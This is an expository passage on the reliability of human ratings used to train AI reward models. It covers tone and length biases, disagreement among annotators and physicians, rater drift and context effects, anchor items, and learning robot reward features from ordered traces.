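The hidden instructions changed the content of the chatbots' responses as well as their style. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, avoided this by changing only words such as "might" and "definitely". Each of 800 people read one AI-written explanation of a moral judgment about a picture and a short text, then said whether its reasoning contained an error. With hedged wording, 50.4% reported an error, compared with 47.0% for neutral and 40.5% for confident wording. Tone had no clear effect on how much people agreed with the judgment or trusted the system.

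These percentages seem to include explanations that had no errors, because the average for flawed explanations alone was about 58%. Confident wording may therefore make people less willing to report any error, rather than worse at finding real ones. Either effect would distort how people order explanations by accuracy.

AI judges can have a similar bias. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed confident and cautious rewrites of the same scientific papers. It accepted only the confident version in 21.0% of reviews and only the cautious version in 2.8%.

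Length may also contaminate ratings. Chen and colleagues found that people rated longer replies as more "factual and informative" (a standardised association of 0.09). The number of figures and capitalised words per 100 words, a rough measure of factual detail, had almost no association with this rating (0.01). A longer reply with the same density contains more facts and may be more informative, so this result doesn't prove bias. Unlike the experiments on tone, the analysis can't show what would happen if only the length changed.

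Asking annotators for their reasons is unlikely to reveal any of these influences. An annotator who finds a reply more accurate because it sounds confident will honestly write that it was more accurate. Only 5.9% of the written explanations collected for *HelpSteer2-Preference* mentioned style. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their guidance kept annotators focused on substance, but style may also have swayed annotators without their noticing.

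### When one word names several concepts

Suppose that a late parcel has made a customer miss a friend's birthday, and two annotators rate four replies for helpfulness from 1 to 5:

| Reply | Annotator who reads "helpful" as informative | Annotator who reads it as supportive |
|---|---|---|
| W: "Use form 12 for a refund. Allow five working days." | 5 | 2 |
| X: "You can claim a refund with form 12. Sorry for the delay." | 4 | 3 |
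| Y: "I'm so sorry, that must have been upsetting. You may be able to get a refund." | 3 | 4 |
| Z: "I'm so sorry you missed the birthday. You had every right to count on us." | 2 | 5 |

Each annotator could repeat their own ratings next week, yet the two rank the four replies in opposite orders (Kendall's tau is −1). Both have an average rating of 3.5, so neither looks stricter. Each reply also averages 3.5 across the two annotators, so the pooled data make all four look equally helpful, which neither annotator believes.

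This is a failure of *measurement invariance*, the condition that a question measures the same thing in the same way for everyone who answers it. Consistency checks can't detect this failure, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria, or using statistical tests developed for exams and surveys.

One such test looks for *differential item functioning*. An exam question functions differently if pupils of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly depending on which group they belong to. For ratings, the analyst can extend the model of strict and lenient annotators with one more term:

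ln(P(rating = k) / P(rating = k − 1)) = x − c_g − d_k + b_g

Here c_g is the general severity of group g, and b_g is the group's extra leniency towards this reply. If the question is invariant, b_g is zero for every group and reply. In the parcel example, the groups are equally strict, but people who want information would have a positive b for W and a negative b for Z. The zero point is a convention, so the analyst needs some replies that both groups are known to interpret the same way, or must assume that the differences average out.

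The test needs known groups to compare, such as annotators from different countries, but we usually don't know which annotators read "helpful" differently. Pooled comparisons can hint that such groups exist. Suppose seven of ten annotators want information and three want support, and the two groups rank responses W, X, Y and Z in opposite orders. W then beats X, X beats Y and Y beats Z 70% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, W should beat Z 93% of the time, but it still wins only 70%, because the same three people disagree every time. If all the annotators share the same unintended reading, however, they won't disagree in a way that a statistical test could detect.

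Ghafouri and colleagues recommend clearer questions when annotators disagree because they understand the criterion differently, but separate reward models for different people may be appropriate when their values differ. These causes are hard to tell apart for evaluative words, since someone may read "helpful" as supportive because they value support.

Real ratings can split in a similar way. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) had people compare scientific texts with a language model's attempts to improve them. Raters tended to find the AI versions clearer, but they split on trustworthiness and authenticity, with some clearly favouring the human originals and others strongly favouring the AI versions. In interviews, five participants said the task was hard, mainly because most of the questions were subjective, with clarity the exception. The split could come from different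 readings of "authentic" or from different attitudes to AI writing. Even a short statement can be ambiguous, as when the students matched statements about studying to unexpected motives.

### Agreement on single attributes

The HelpSteer2 data show how well annotators agree on each of the five attributes. The figures below are kappas that penalise large differences more heavily, at three stages of the project:

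| Attribute | First ratings | After improvements | After final filtering | Standard deviation of final ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 1.27 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 1.27 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.65 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.70 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.76 |

Measured by kappa, agreement is much lower on coherence, complexity and verbosity than on helpfulness. But kappa is lower when most responses get similar ratings, because less disagreement is then expected by chance. The average coherence rating was 3.64 out of 4, so there was little real variation in coherence to agree about.

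The last two columns let us estimate how much two annotators typically disagreed. For this kappa, the squared difference expected by chance between two ratings is about twice their variance, or 3.2 for helpfulness and 0.84 for coherence. Multiplying by 1 − κ gives observed squared differences of 0.67 and 0.48, so two annotators typically differed by about 0.8 points on helpfulness and 0.7 on coherence. The annotators were therefore about equally precise on both attributes. Their ordering of these responses by coherence is still less reliable, because the noise is similar but the real differences are smaller. To train a coherence component, a developer would need responses that differ more in coherence.

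Experts also disagree about specific criteria. In HealthBench, a benchmark for medical AI, physicians judge whether a response meets a criterion, such as asking for missing information or referring an emergency. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 34 criteria. Most cases had two judges, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of judgments were "met", chance alone would give about 35% disagreement, so alpha is only about 0.36.

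The disagreement rate ranged from 19.2% for criteria about expressing uncertainty to 30.0% for those about seeking context. Differences in strictness between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The rest came from the particular case, a physician's reaction to it, or a physician's own inconsistency. Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't separate these because no physician judged the same case twice.

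Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the request was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.4% where only the medicine was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. A physician may have to guess what an unclear request meant before judging whether the response handled it properly, and two physicians may guess differently.

There is weak evidence that people agree more on concrete concepts than on evaluative ones. In HelpSteer2, agreement was higher on verbosity than on coherence or complexity. When people rated how similar two chatbot responses were, they agreed more on form than on meaning. In HealthBench, the odds of disagreement were about 22% higher for each standard deviation increase in how evaluative a criterion's wording was. However, wording and length together explained only 1.2% of the variation in disagreement, and the three AI models that classified the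 criteria often differed on which ones were evaluative.

Agreement can also differ widely between two evaluative concepts. The student annotators of *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, agreed 86% of the time on harmlessness and 70% on helpfulness. One explanation is that telling a refusal from dangerous instructions is easier than telling two decent answers apart.

Hosking and colleagues report agreement (Gwet's AC1) of 0.94 on whether a response was a refusal and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error, and they attribute the difference to the effort of fact-checking. But AC1 is high whenever few responses are flagged. Two people who each flagged a random 2% of responses would score about 0.96, and refusals were about that rare. So these figures don't show that people judge refusals more reliably than factual errors, though that is probably true.

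### Whether narrower criteria raise agreement

Dividing overall quality into narrow criteria should help if people otherwise pay attention to different things, and they often do. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to extract the qualities that annotators had praised or criticised in free-text feedback, such as clarity or accuracy. It then kept a quality only if every other annotator of the same response had mentioned a similar one, which left about 100,000 of the original 1.2 million entries. The filter was deliberately strict, and annotators who didn't mention a quality may not have disagreed about it. Still, the result suggests that annotators need to be told which quality to judge.

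However, naming the quality doesn't guarantee agreement. Wang and colleagues found that, before filtering, HelpSteer2 annotators agreed more on their overall comparisons (0.489) than on their first ratings of any of the five attributes. The figures after filtering are harder to compare, because the researchers filtered the comparisons by how well annotators agreed on them, but filtered the ratings by agreement on helpfulness.

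This is evidence against the claim that narrower criteria always raise agreement, but it isn't a clean test. People compared responses for the overall question and rated them for the others, and the responses varied little in coherence. A fair test would use the same format for every question and responses that differ equally on each attribute.

*RLBFF* also argues for yes-or-no questions, because people may disagree about whether a response is "concise" or "very concise" but agree that it is concise. People can still disagree about where "concise" begins, and the HealthBench physicians often disagreed on yes-or-no questions. Yes-or-no questions also discard the order among the responses that pass.

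### What definitions, examples and training change

Written definitions don't seem to be enough to make annotators agree. The guidelines for the *HelpSteer* dataset (2023) defined each attribute and every rating level and included annotated examples. HelpSteer2 took most of its guidelines from them, yet its first ratings had inter-annotator kappas between 0.169 and 0.472.

The HelpSteer2 team then clarified difficult cases, such as whether coherence depends on earlier turns in the conversation and how to rate helpfulness when a request is unclear. Agreement rose on every attribute and more than doubled on coherence. But the team also kept only the three most similar annotations for each response and removed annotators who often disagreed with others. In total, it discarded about half of all annotations. Such filtering raises agreement by itself, so we can't tell from these figures how much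 the clarifications helped.

The final filter removed responses on which annotators still differed widely about helpfulness. This raised kappa by 0.085 for helpfulness and by 0.078 for correctness, but by only 0.012 for verbosity. So people who disagreed about a response's helpfulness often disagreed about its correctness too, which is consistent with the overlapping errors described above.

The effect of stricter recruitment is also hard to isolate. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) required annotators to have relevant degrees for science questions, work experience for programming and fluency for other languages. Agreement on overall preference reached 0.890 after filtering, which the researchers credit to recruitment, quality control and the removal of outliers. They don't report how much each contributed.

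Training can also change how people use a scale. Annotators from one company judged the general, science and programming questions, and mostly called one response "better" or "much better". Annotators from another company judged the multilingual questions, and more often chose "slightly better". The researchers suggest that the first company may have trained people to give stronger judgments, although the multilingual questions may also have been easier. Kappa was 0.896 for the general questions and 0.857 for the multilingual ones, but the stronger judgments account for most of that difference. Two annotators typically differed by about 0.9 points in both groups, by the same calculation as for HelpSteer2.

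The order of the questions can affect people's ratings. In Hosking and colleagues' study, people who had just checked a response for specific errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than did scores from people who hadn't checked. A list of criteria therefore affects what people notice, so adding a component to the list may change how they rate the others.

None of these projects randomly assigned annotators to different definitions, examples or training, which would be the direct way to measure their effects. Such an experiment would also need to compare the annotators' answers with benchmark ratings, which Eckes describes as ratings experts have agreed on for a set of typical performances. If it measured only agreement between annotators, training that taught them all to treat longer replies as more helpful would look like a success.

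## How standards drift over time and with context

Annotators who understand a concept correctly can still apply it more strictly in one week than in the next. Suppose an annotator rates replies 1, 2 or 3 for politeness and, as in the threshold model, latent values of 0 and 1 separate the categories. Between two sessions the annotator becomes more lenient, and the thresholds fall to −0.5 and 0.5. A reply with a latent value of 0.8 gets a 2 in the first session, and a reply with a latent value of 0.6 gets a 3 in the second. Each session's ratings are in the right order, but the merged ratings rank the less polite reply higher.

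A reversal like this happens only when both replies lie between the old and new positions of the same threshold. If latent values follow a standard bell curve, about 34% of replies would get a higher rating in the second session than in the first, but only about 3% of pairs with one reply from each session would end up in the wrong order. The change in the average can be a bigger problem. If the second session's replies come from a newer chatbot, that chatbot would score 0.34 points higher without being any more polite.

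### What can drift, and what comparisons remove

In this example, only the thresholds moved. Asking annotators which of two replies is more polite avoids this problem, because they compare the replies directly, without thresholds. Graded comparisons only partly avoid it, because the thresholds between labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better" can also move.

The amount of noise can also change as annotators gain practice or get tired, and this affects comparisons too. If D beats C 84% of the time when the annotator is fresh, and tiredness doubles the noise, D wins only 69% of the time. D still comes out ahead, but a model that assumes constant noise will estimate the distance between them as half as large.

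*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses a data set in which 2,571 crowd workers each labelled 200 images in sequence, with an average accuracy of 94.9%. One worker improved over the first images, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined in the second half and partly recovered. The paper presents this worker and two others because their accuracy changed so clearly, so they don't show how common such changes are.

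Finally, the concept itself can change. An annotator judging politeness might at first consider only courteous wording and later also count offers of help, so comparisons from the two periods could contradict each other. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes this *criteria drift* in people who graded the output of language models. They refined their criteria as they read, so the criteria depended on which outputs they had read. Teachers do the same when they revise a marking scheme after seeing common errors. The later criteria may well be better, but the earlier grades don't follow them, so the paper suggests asking people to regrade old examples.

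### How surrounding examples affect a rating

In 1965 the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed *range–frequency theory*, which holds that people rate an item by its position among the other items they have seen. If x is the item's value, its position is

J = w · (x − min) / (max − min) + (1 − w) · (rank − 1) / (N − 1)

Min and max are the lowest and highest values in the context, and rank is the item's position among the N items, counting from the lowest. The range part measures how far up the range the item lies. The frequency part reflects raters' tendency to use all the categories about equally often. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two parts. On a five-point scale, the rating is 1 + 4J.

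Suppose w is one half and the replies in one session have politeness values of 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10. The reply with value 5 is in the middle of both the range and the ranking, so it gets a rating of 3. In the next session most replies are courteous, with values of 0, 6, 8, 9 and 10. The reply with value 6 is 60% of the way up the range but only second from the bottom in the ranking, so J is 0.425 and the rating is 2.7. It gets a lower rating than the reply with value 5, even though it is more polite. The order within each session is still correct, because both parts of the formula rise with x.

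Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, tested how ratings change when listeners hear a narrower range of quality. In an earlier experiment, listeners had rated the quality of recordings from 187 sources, mostly speech synthesisers, on a five-point scale. Cooper and Yamagishi played new listeners recordings from only the best 93, 46, 23 or 11 sources. In each test, the source whose average rating fell most lost between 0.89 and 1.28 points. None of the recordings from the top 11 sources had received a 1 in the original experiment, but many did when listeners heard nothing worse. Listeners still used the higher ratings more often, so they kept some sense of absolute quality.

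Some of the falls may reflect differences between the two groups of listeners. Luck in the original ratings can't explain the largest ones, because each source had 304 ratings.

The narrower range also separated the top 11 sources more clearly, raising the number of pairs with a statistically significant difference from 2 to 25, out of 55. Developers who want a fine-grained ranking of good replies may therefore do better to show annotators only good replies, as long as they don't merge the ratings with those from a more varied set.

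A rating can also depend on the item rated just before it. With *contrast*, a neutral reply seems curt after a very courteous one. With *assimilation*, the rating shifts towards the previous one, so the neutral reply is rated as more courteous. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports a case of contrast, in which an annotator noticed giving lower scores to texts that followed several highly subjective ones. This is one person's impression, but the paper also lists order effects in ratings of emotional intensity, product reviews and hate speech.

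An annotator's scores may also become more extreme during a session. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) reports an experiment in which 240 workers scored the same five items, with two workers for each of the 120 possible orders. The two lowest items got lower average scores the later they appeared, and the highest item got somewhat higher ones. The paper suggests that workers score cautiously at first because more extreme items may follow. Randomizing the order separately for each annotator stops this from favouring particular items on average, but each rating still depends on its position.

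### When one kind of example becomes rare

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some participants, who then began to call dots blue that they would earlier have called purple. Participants who saw a constant share of blue dots didn't change their standard.

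The shift occurred even when the researchers told participants that blue dots would definitely become rarer, when they asked participants to be consistent, and when they also paid them for consistency. A sudden drop in the number of blue dots had the same effect as a gradual one. When blue dots became more common, the effect reversed and people called fewer dots blue.

Levari and colleagues found the same pattern for more complex concepts. In a series of 800 faces, people judged more of the ambiguous ones to be threatening once threatening faces became rare. In a series of 240 research proposals, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones once unethical proposals became rare. The proposal task resembles labelling replies as harmful, since both require people to judge text by an evaluative concept.

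One explanation, from range–frequency theory, is that an ambiguous dot ranks higher in blueness once most dots are purple. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment by Levari that supports this. The effect shrank or disappeared when Levari widened the range of the rare category so that ambiguous items kept the same relative position.

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. People searching simulated X-ray images of luggage for weapons missed a much larger share of them when 2% of bags contained one than when 50% did. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, traced these opposite effects to feedback. They analysed data from 51 people who judged coloured dots both with and without being told after each answer whether it was right. In each condition, the share of blue dots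 fell from 50% to 10% after the first 200 of 600 trials. People then called more of the ambiguous dots blue without feedback, as in the earlier study, but fewer with it.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less often and compensate, while people with feedback notice that more of their mistakes are false alarms and become more cautious. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of 62 results from visual search, also found that feedback strengthens the shift towards caution. The shift was larger when prevalence differed more.

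Annotators who judge politeness or harmfulness rarely get feedback on each judgment, because there is usually no known correct answer, so their standard is more likely to expand as examples become rare. But feedback during training could have a lasting influence. In a second experiment by Lyu and colleagues, which used rounded and bumpy shapes, people who started with feedback kept their cautious standard after the feedback stopped and showed no expansion.

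The shift called "concept change" seems to be mainly a change in the threshold. In the dot experiment, people could still tell bluer dots from more purple ones about as well as before, and only the point at which they said "blue" moved. An order built from comparisons could therefore stay the same. Comparisons may not remove every effect of context, though. In *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, people judged which colours were similar, without naming categories, and perceived similarity also changed when 90% of the colours came from one category. This could change the distances between colours without changing their order.

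The effect also doesn't appear for every person or every concept. Albrecht and Spektor cite studies that found it in judgments of women's body size but not men's, which suggests that learned social standards can limit it. Ammalainen and Eppinger, in *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, note that some people, particularly older adults, aren't susceptible. Results from dots and faces are therefore a reason to check ratings of harmfulness for drift, but we can't use them to predict how large the drift will be.

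### Drift in exam scoring

Essay scoring provides more direct evidence, because examiners score thousands of essays by a fixed standard. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, distinguish three pairs of changes. Primacy and recency effects are changes in a rater's severity between the start and end of scoring. Centrality is a rater's increasing use of the middle of the scale, and extremism is increasing use of the ends. Practice makes a rater more accurate, and fatigue makes a rater less accurate.

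In simulated data, their methods usually identified raters whose severity or use of the scale had changed at least moderately. The methods detected practice or fatigue more than half the time only when the effect was very large. Changes in noise, which comparisons don't remove, are therefore hard to detect too.

Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, looked for changes in how raters scored the 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English literature, a university-level exam for American secondary-school pupils. Some raters' accuracy changed significantly as scoring progressed, and some raters changed how they used the scale's categories.

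Statistically significant drift may still have little effect on final scores. Palermo, Bunch and Ridge (2019), in *Scoring Stability in a Large‐Scale Assessment Program*, followed the scoring of school tests in several American states over three years. Scoring in mathematics was fairly stable. Raters became slightly stricter on short English answers and some essay traits, and moderately more lenient on other essay traits. According to Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019), the cumulative effect on pupils' results was less than one point, on tests whose scores spanned 432 to 582 points.

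This finding is reassuring about well-run exams, but it applies less well to reward data. A pupil's exam result combines many answers, and opposite drifts on different traits can partly cancel out. A reward component for a single trait would include all of that trait's drift.

*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (Palermo, 2022) describes how the company also monitors its raters. Raters had to pass a test before starting, and 5% of the answers they scored were hidden checks that experts had already scored. In one season, 1,329 raters gave these checks 644,670 scores. On a scale from 0 to 2, their scores differed from the experts' by 0.15 points on average, or about one point for every seven answers. The raters as a group became neither more nor less accurate over time, but individual raters' accuracy varied significantly from day to day. A stable average can therefore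 hide drift in individuals, which matters if a developer gets most labels for one concept from a few people.

### Detecting and correcting drift

The hidden checks are a form of *anchor item*, an example with a known or fixed value that annotators judge repeatedly. *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition* (2007) shows why anchors are useful even when experts can't check every rating. Each exam essay received only one rating, so the researchers couldn't compare raters using those essays alone. They therefore had experienced raters agree on scores for a set of benchmark essays, then gave copies to the other raters during scoring.

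A developer collecting reward data can check for drift by including the same replies, called anchors, in every session and comparing their average ratings. Suppose an annotator rates 50 anchors in each of two sessions, and repeated ratings of one reply have a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The estimated change in the average then has a standard error of 0.7 × √(2/50) = 0.14 points, which is small enough to detect a shift of 0.5 points but not one of 0.1.

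Anchors should cover the whole scale, because drift can change the ratings of some items and not others. In the opening example, a reply worth 0.2 gets a 2 in both sessions, while one worth 0.7 moves from 2 to 3. Covering the whole scale also helps to distinguish a shift from a stretch. Anchors should look like ordinary work too, since annotators who recognise one may repeat their old answer, as they might in a short-interval retest.

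Anchors don't prevent drift, however. Cooper and Yamagishi describe an experiment in which listeners heard the same anchor recordings in each test, yet the scores of other recordings changed with the proportion of good and bad recordings in the test.

To put comparisons from separate sessions on one scale, the developer also needs annotators to compare replies across sessions. Suppose D scored 1.0 in the first session and a new reply, F, scored 0.4 in the second. If annotators then compare D with F directly and split evenly, the two are equally polite, so the developer has to add 0.6 to every score from the second session.

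Under Bradley–Terry, 100 comparisons between evenly matched replies estimate this correction with a standard error of about 0.2, if the scores within each session are accurate. Using many different pairs is safer than repeating one, because an ambiguous reply could distort the correction for a whole session. It also lets us compare the corrections that different pairs imply. If some imply 0.6 and others −0.5, and noise can't explain the difference, the annotators may have changed what they mean by "polite", which no single correction will fix.

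For ratings, the many-facet Rasch model can account for changes in severity over time by giving each annotator a separate severity value for each period. Some versions estimate these values independently. Others assume that an annotator's severity is usually close to what it was in the previous period, which gives steadier estimates when there are few ratings per period.

This model still needs anchors or another link between periods, for the same reason it needs overlap between annotators. Mixing old and new replies in random order in every session is a simple precaution, so that any change in severity affects both equally.

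### Judging a model that keeps improving

Reward data are particularly prone to drift because training changes the replies that annotators see. Suppose annotators label a reply harmful when its latent harmfulness exceeds 1, and the harmfulness of replies follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They will label 16% of replies harmful. Training then lowers the average to −0.5, so annotators using the old threshold would label only 7% harmful. But if the threshold has meanwhile fallen to 0.5, they will still label 16% harmful, and the developer will see no progress. The pooled labels will also be inconsistent, since a reply with a harmfulness of 0.7 is labelled harmless in the early data and harmful in the later data.

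Listeners' standards for synthetic speech may also have risen. Cooper and Yamagishi note that the speech system Tacotron 2 averaged ratings of 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022, but they caution that these tests used different listeners, sentences and versions of the system. In a more controlled study they cite, listeners rated three systems from 2013 alongside four modern ones. The older systems' ratings fell by a full point, but their ranking stayed the same.

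Developers often pool preference data from successive versions of a model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training for Meta's language model, with new human preferences collected in each. The developers made the prompts harder as the model improved, and they trained each round's reward model on all the preference data available. Annotators compared replies instead of rating them singly, which protects the order from changes in how harshly they judge. But they also rated the strength of each preference on four levels, from "marginally better" to "significantly better", and the meaning of these labels could have drifted.

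*Llama 2* (2023) reports on 14 weekly batches containing over a million comparisons. Over the batches, the share of pairs that annotators called "negligibly better" or were unsure about rose dramatically, while "significantly better" became less common. The developers think this happened because the replies had all become good and were harder to choose between. This is plausible, but the trend would be the same if annotators had come to expect larger differences before calling a reply "significantly better". New annotators also joined during this period. Having current annotators rejudge some of the first week's pairs would help to separate these explanations.

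Reward models can also be poor at predicting preferences in new batches of comparisons. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes repeated improvements to chatbots already in use, reward models trained on earlier batches were right on about 55–60% of later comparisons in one kind of data and 50–55% in another. Guessing would be right 50% of the time in both. Adding a new batch to the training data improved accuracy on that batch but did little for earlier ones. The paper concludes that each batch contains relatively distinct preference patterns. The patterns could differ because standards changed or because the replies did, and accuracy would also fall if the replies in later pairs were closer in quality.

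Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, separated some of these influences in a study of an AI agent that conducts job interviews. One reviewer scored recordings from every batch between March and August 2026. A second reviewer joined in May and scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower. The raw average barely changed over the period. After adjustment for the reviewers, the agent's score rose by 0.53 standard deviations, so the stricter reviewer's arrival had hidden the improvement.

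The gap between the two reviewers was mainly a lasting difference in severity, and their drift relative to each other was much smaller. Across the nine batches that both scored, the gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.90, which is more variation than chance would explain. The batch figures imply that the true gap varied by roughly 0.1 standard deviations.

The gap also depended on the criterion. It was 1.40 standard deviations for delays, where reviewers had to decide when a pause was too long, but close to zero for whether the video froze. Politeness and harmfulness are matters of degree, so judging them is probably more like judging delays. But if both reviewers had become stricter or more lenient together, the data would look the same as if the agent had changed.

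Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions might change what many annotators favour in a reply. Averaging their judgments wouldn't remove a change they share. The paper gives a plan for testing this hypothesis but doesn't measure the effect. They note that preference data often include the time of each judgment, but rarely what the annotator had seen before or how long they had been working, and not always which annotator made it. Without such records, researchers can't check for drift afterwards.

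*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) measured drift on a single attribute in a small study. Two annotators labelled passages from research papers, with "annoying" as one of the labels. Among 80 hidden repeats, one annotator gave the same label 61 times and the other 67 times. For passages from 2026, the second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so the standard seems to have changed between sittings. The researchers had analysed the first batch before the second began, which may have influenced the labels. The repeats are too few to confirm the change, since this annotator switched to "annoying" only twice and never switched away from it.

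## How a reward component is trained from ordered examples

After people have ordered some examples, a developer still needs a function that can score examples nobody has judged. The feature traces that Bobu and colleagues collected with a robot arm show step by step how to train one.

### From one movement to hundreds of comparisons

In a trace for closeness to a laptop, the person moves the robot's hand from directly above the laptop out to a comfortable distance. As the hand moves, the robot repeatedly records its state, including the positions of its joints and nearby objects. The method assumes that each recorded state has at least as much of the feature as every later one.

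The traces in the reward experiments averaged 31 states, which gives 465 earlier–later pairs per trace and about 4,650 for ten traces.

A neural network φ then learns to assign each state a number. Training uses the Bradley–Terry form, with φ as the latent value, and minimises the *ordering loss*:

L_ord = −Σ log [exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))]

The sum covers every pair in which s comes before s′ in a trace. A pair adds 0.69 to the loss if the network scores both states equally, 0.05 if it scores the earlier state 3 units higher, and 3.05 if it scores the earlier state 3 units lower.

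This loss orders the states within each trace but doesn't connect the traces. One trace could run from 10 down to 8 and another from 3 down to 1. A second loss therefore pushes all starting states towards one value and all final states towards another:

L_equal = −Σ [log P(s ≻ s′) + log P(s′ ≻ s)]

Here P is the same Bradley–Terry probability, and the sum covers every pair of starting states and every pair of final states. A pair adds the least to the sum (1.39) when its two scores are equal, and adds 3.10 when they differ by 3 units.

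The total loss is L_ord + λ · L_equal. Ten traces give only 90 endpoint pairs, which would have little influence next to 4,650 ordered pairs. The researchers therefore included each endpoint pair five times and set λ to 10, so the 90 pairs count roughly as much as 4,500 pairs would.

The assumption of equal endpoints doesn't hold for some features. For example, one of the robot's tasks was to avoid the space above two objects and, less strictly, the space between them. For these features, the person can state where a trace starts and ends as a percentage of the feature's full range. This requires the numerical judgments that traces were meant to avoid, but only two per trace.

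### How much evidence a trace contains

Thirty of the 465 pairs from one trace compare neighbouring states, and the other 435 follow from those by transitivity, so the pairs are not independent judgments. Even the thirty are not independent, because they come from a single movement in which the person mainly decided where to start, which way to go and when to stop. As with any ranking split into pairs, the pairs can't form a cycle, so a developer can't use them to detect a confused teacher.

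One mistake in the ordering can make many pairs wrong. A state placed d positions from where it belongs is in the wrong order with d other states. If the first of 31 states belongs at the end, 30 of the 465 pairs are wrong, or 6.5%. Reversing a stretch of ten states makes 45 pairs wrong.

Training is especially sensitive to errors in a trace's endpoints. Someone who starts a trace beside the laptop instead of above it may still order all 465 pairs correctly. But the second loss treats that starting state as equal to the starts of the nine other traces, and the extra weight makes those nine pairs count as much as 450 ordered pairs.

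More traces help only if they differ. Suppose every trace moves away from the laptop and towards the robot's right. "Further right" then fits every pair as well as "further from the laptop" does, so the network may learn "further right" even if the person judged distance from the laptop without error.

Bobu and colleagues encountered a version of this problem. They described each state with 36 numbers, 27 for positions and 9 for the orientation of the robot's hand. When the network received all 36, it learned two of the six features much worse, which the researchers attribute to accidental correlations between the inputs. In the main experiments, they gave it only the positions or only the orientation. They also tried an automatic rule for choosing between the two, which chose correctly about 85% of the time.

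### What the robot studies tested

In the first tests, an expert who knew the algorithm taught a real robot arm six features, including height above a table, the tilt of a cup and closeness to a laptop. The researchers had a formula for each feature, such as max(0.3 − d, 0) for closeness to the laptop, where d is the horizontal distance in metres. They compared the network's scores with the formulas' values at 10,000 positions, many of them far from any trace.

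The error generally fell as the number of traces rose. Four traces were enough for height and for closeness to the laptop. For the feature with two objects, the network learned the general shape but missed the details. It learned the details too when the researchers gave it only the nine coordinates that mattered.

Twelve people from a university campus then tried the method. All were aged 18 to 30 and had a technical background, and eleven were men. Because of the pandemic, they dragged a simulated arm with a mouse. After a practice round on a different feature, each gave ten traces for height above the table, closeness to the laptop and closeness to a person.

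The resulting features had far less error than an untrained network (p < 0.0001), and their error was not significantly different from that of the experts' features (p = 0.096). There could still be a real difference with a p-value that low, and Bobu and colleagues expect some loss of quality with non-experts. Participants who did better than average on all three features were also more certain that the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw the results. A teacher's doubts may therefore be a useful warning, though twelve people are too few to be sure.

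The remaining errors mattered more when several learned features were combined in one reward. When the robot lacked only one feature, using a participant-taught version of it gave a more accurate reward than learning directly from demonstrations, but there was no reliable advantage when participants taught every feature. In the first case, one of the two features in the reward came from an exact formula, so people's errors affected less of the reward. The comparison also favoured the demonstrations, because an expert had given them on the physical robot.

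These studies measured the error of the trained network but not the quality of the traces. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the traces "only noisily satisfy" their assumptions, but they don't report how many earlier–later pairs were in the right order, which they could have calculated from the formulas. The network's error is a poor substitute for that count, because training can average out mistakes in the traces, and the error can still be high if good traces cover too little of the space.

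All six features were also spatial. The researchers told participants which features to teach, and the practice round began with a plot of the correct values, which no one could draw for politeness. Bobu and colleagues note that people might not know how to teach something as abstract as comfort, even if they knew they wanted it.

Later work has mostly used features with a known formula. *Extended Reality System for Robotic Learning from Human Demonstration* (2024) collected traces for three of the same features through an extended-reality system instead of on the physical robot. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) added traces in which the robot's surroundings change, but the researchers made these traces themselves.

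*Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) had no formula to compare its learned models against. Twelve people taught a robot how their preferences about its distance from a person and from a stove depended on the situation. They then ranked four unlabelled models by how well each captured what they wanted. The models had learned from 0, 25, 50 or 100 of their answers. Such a ranking can show whether more answers help, but someone who misunderstood the feature while teaching could misjudge the models in the same way.

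### Ordering whole clips

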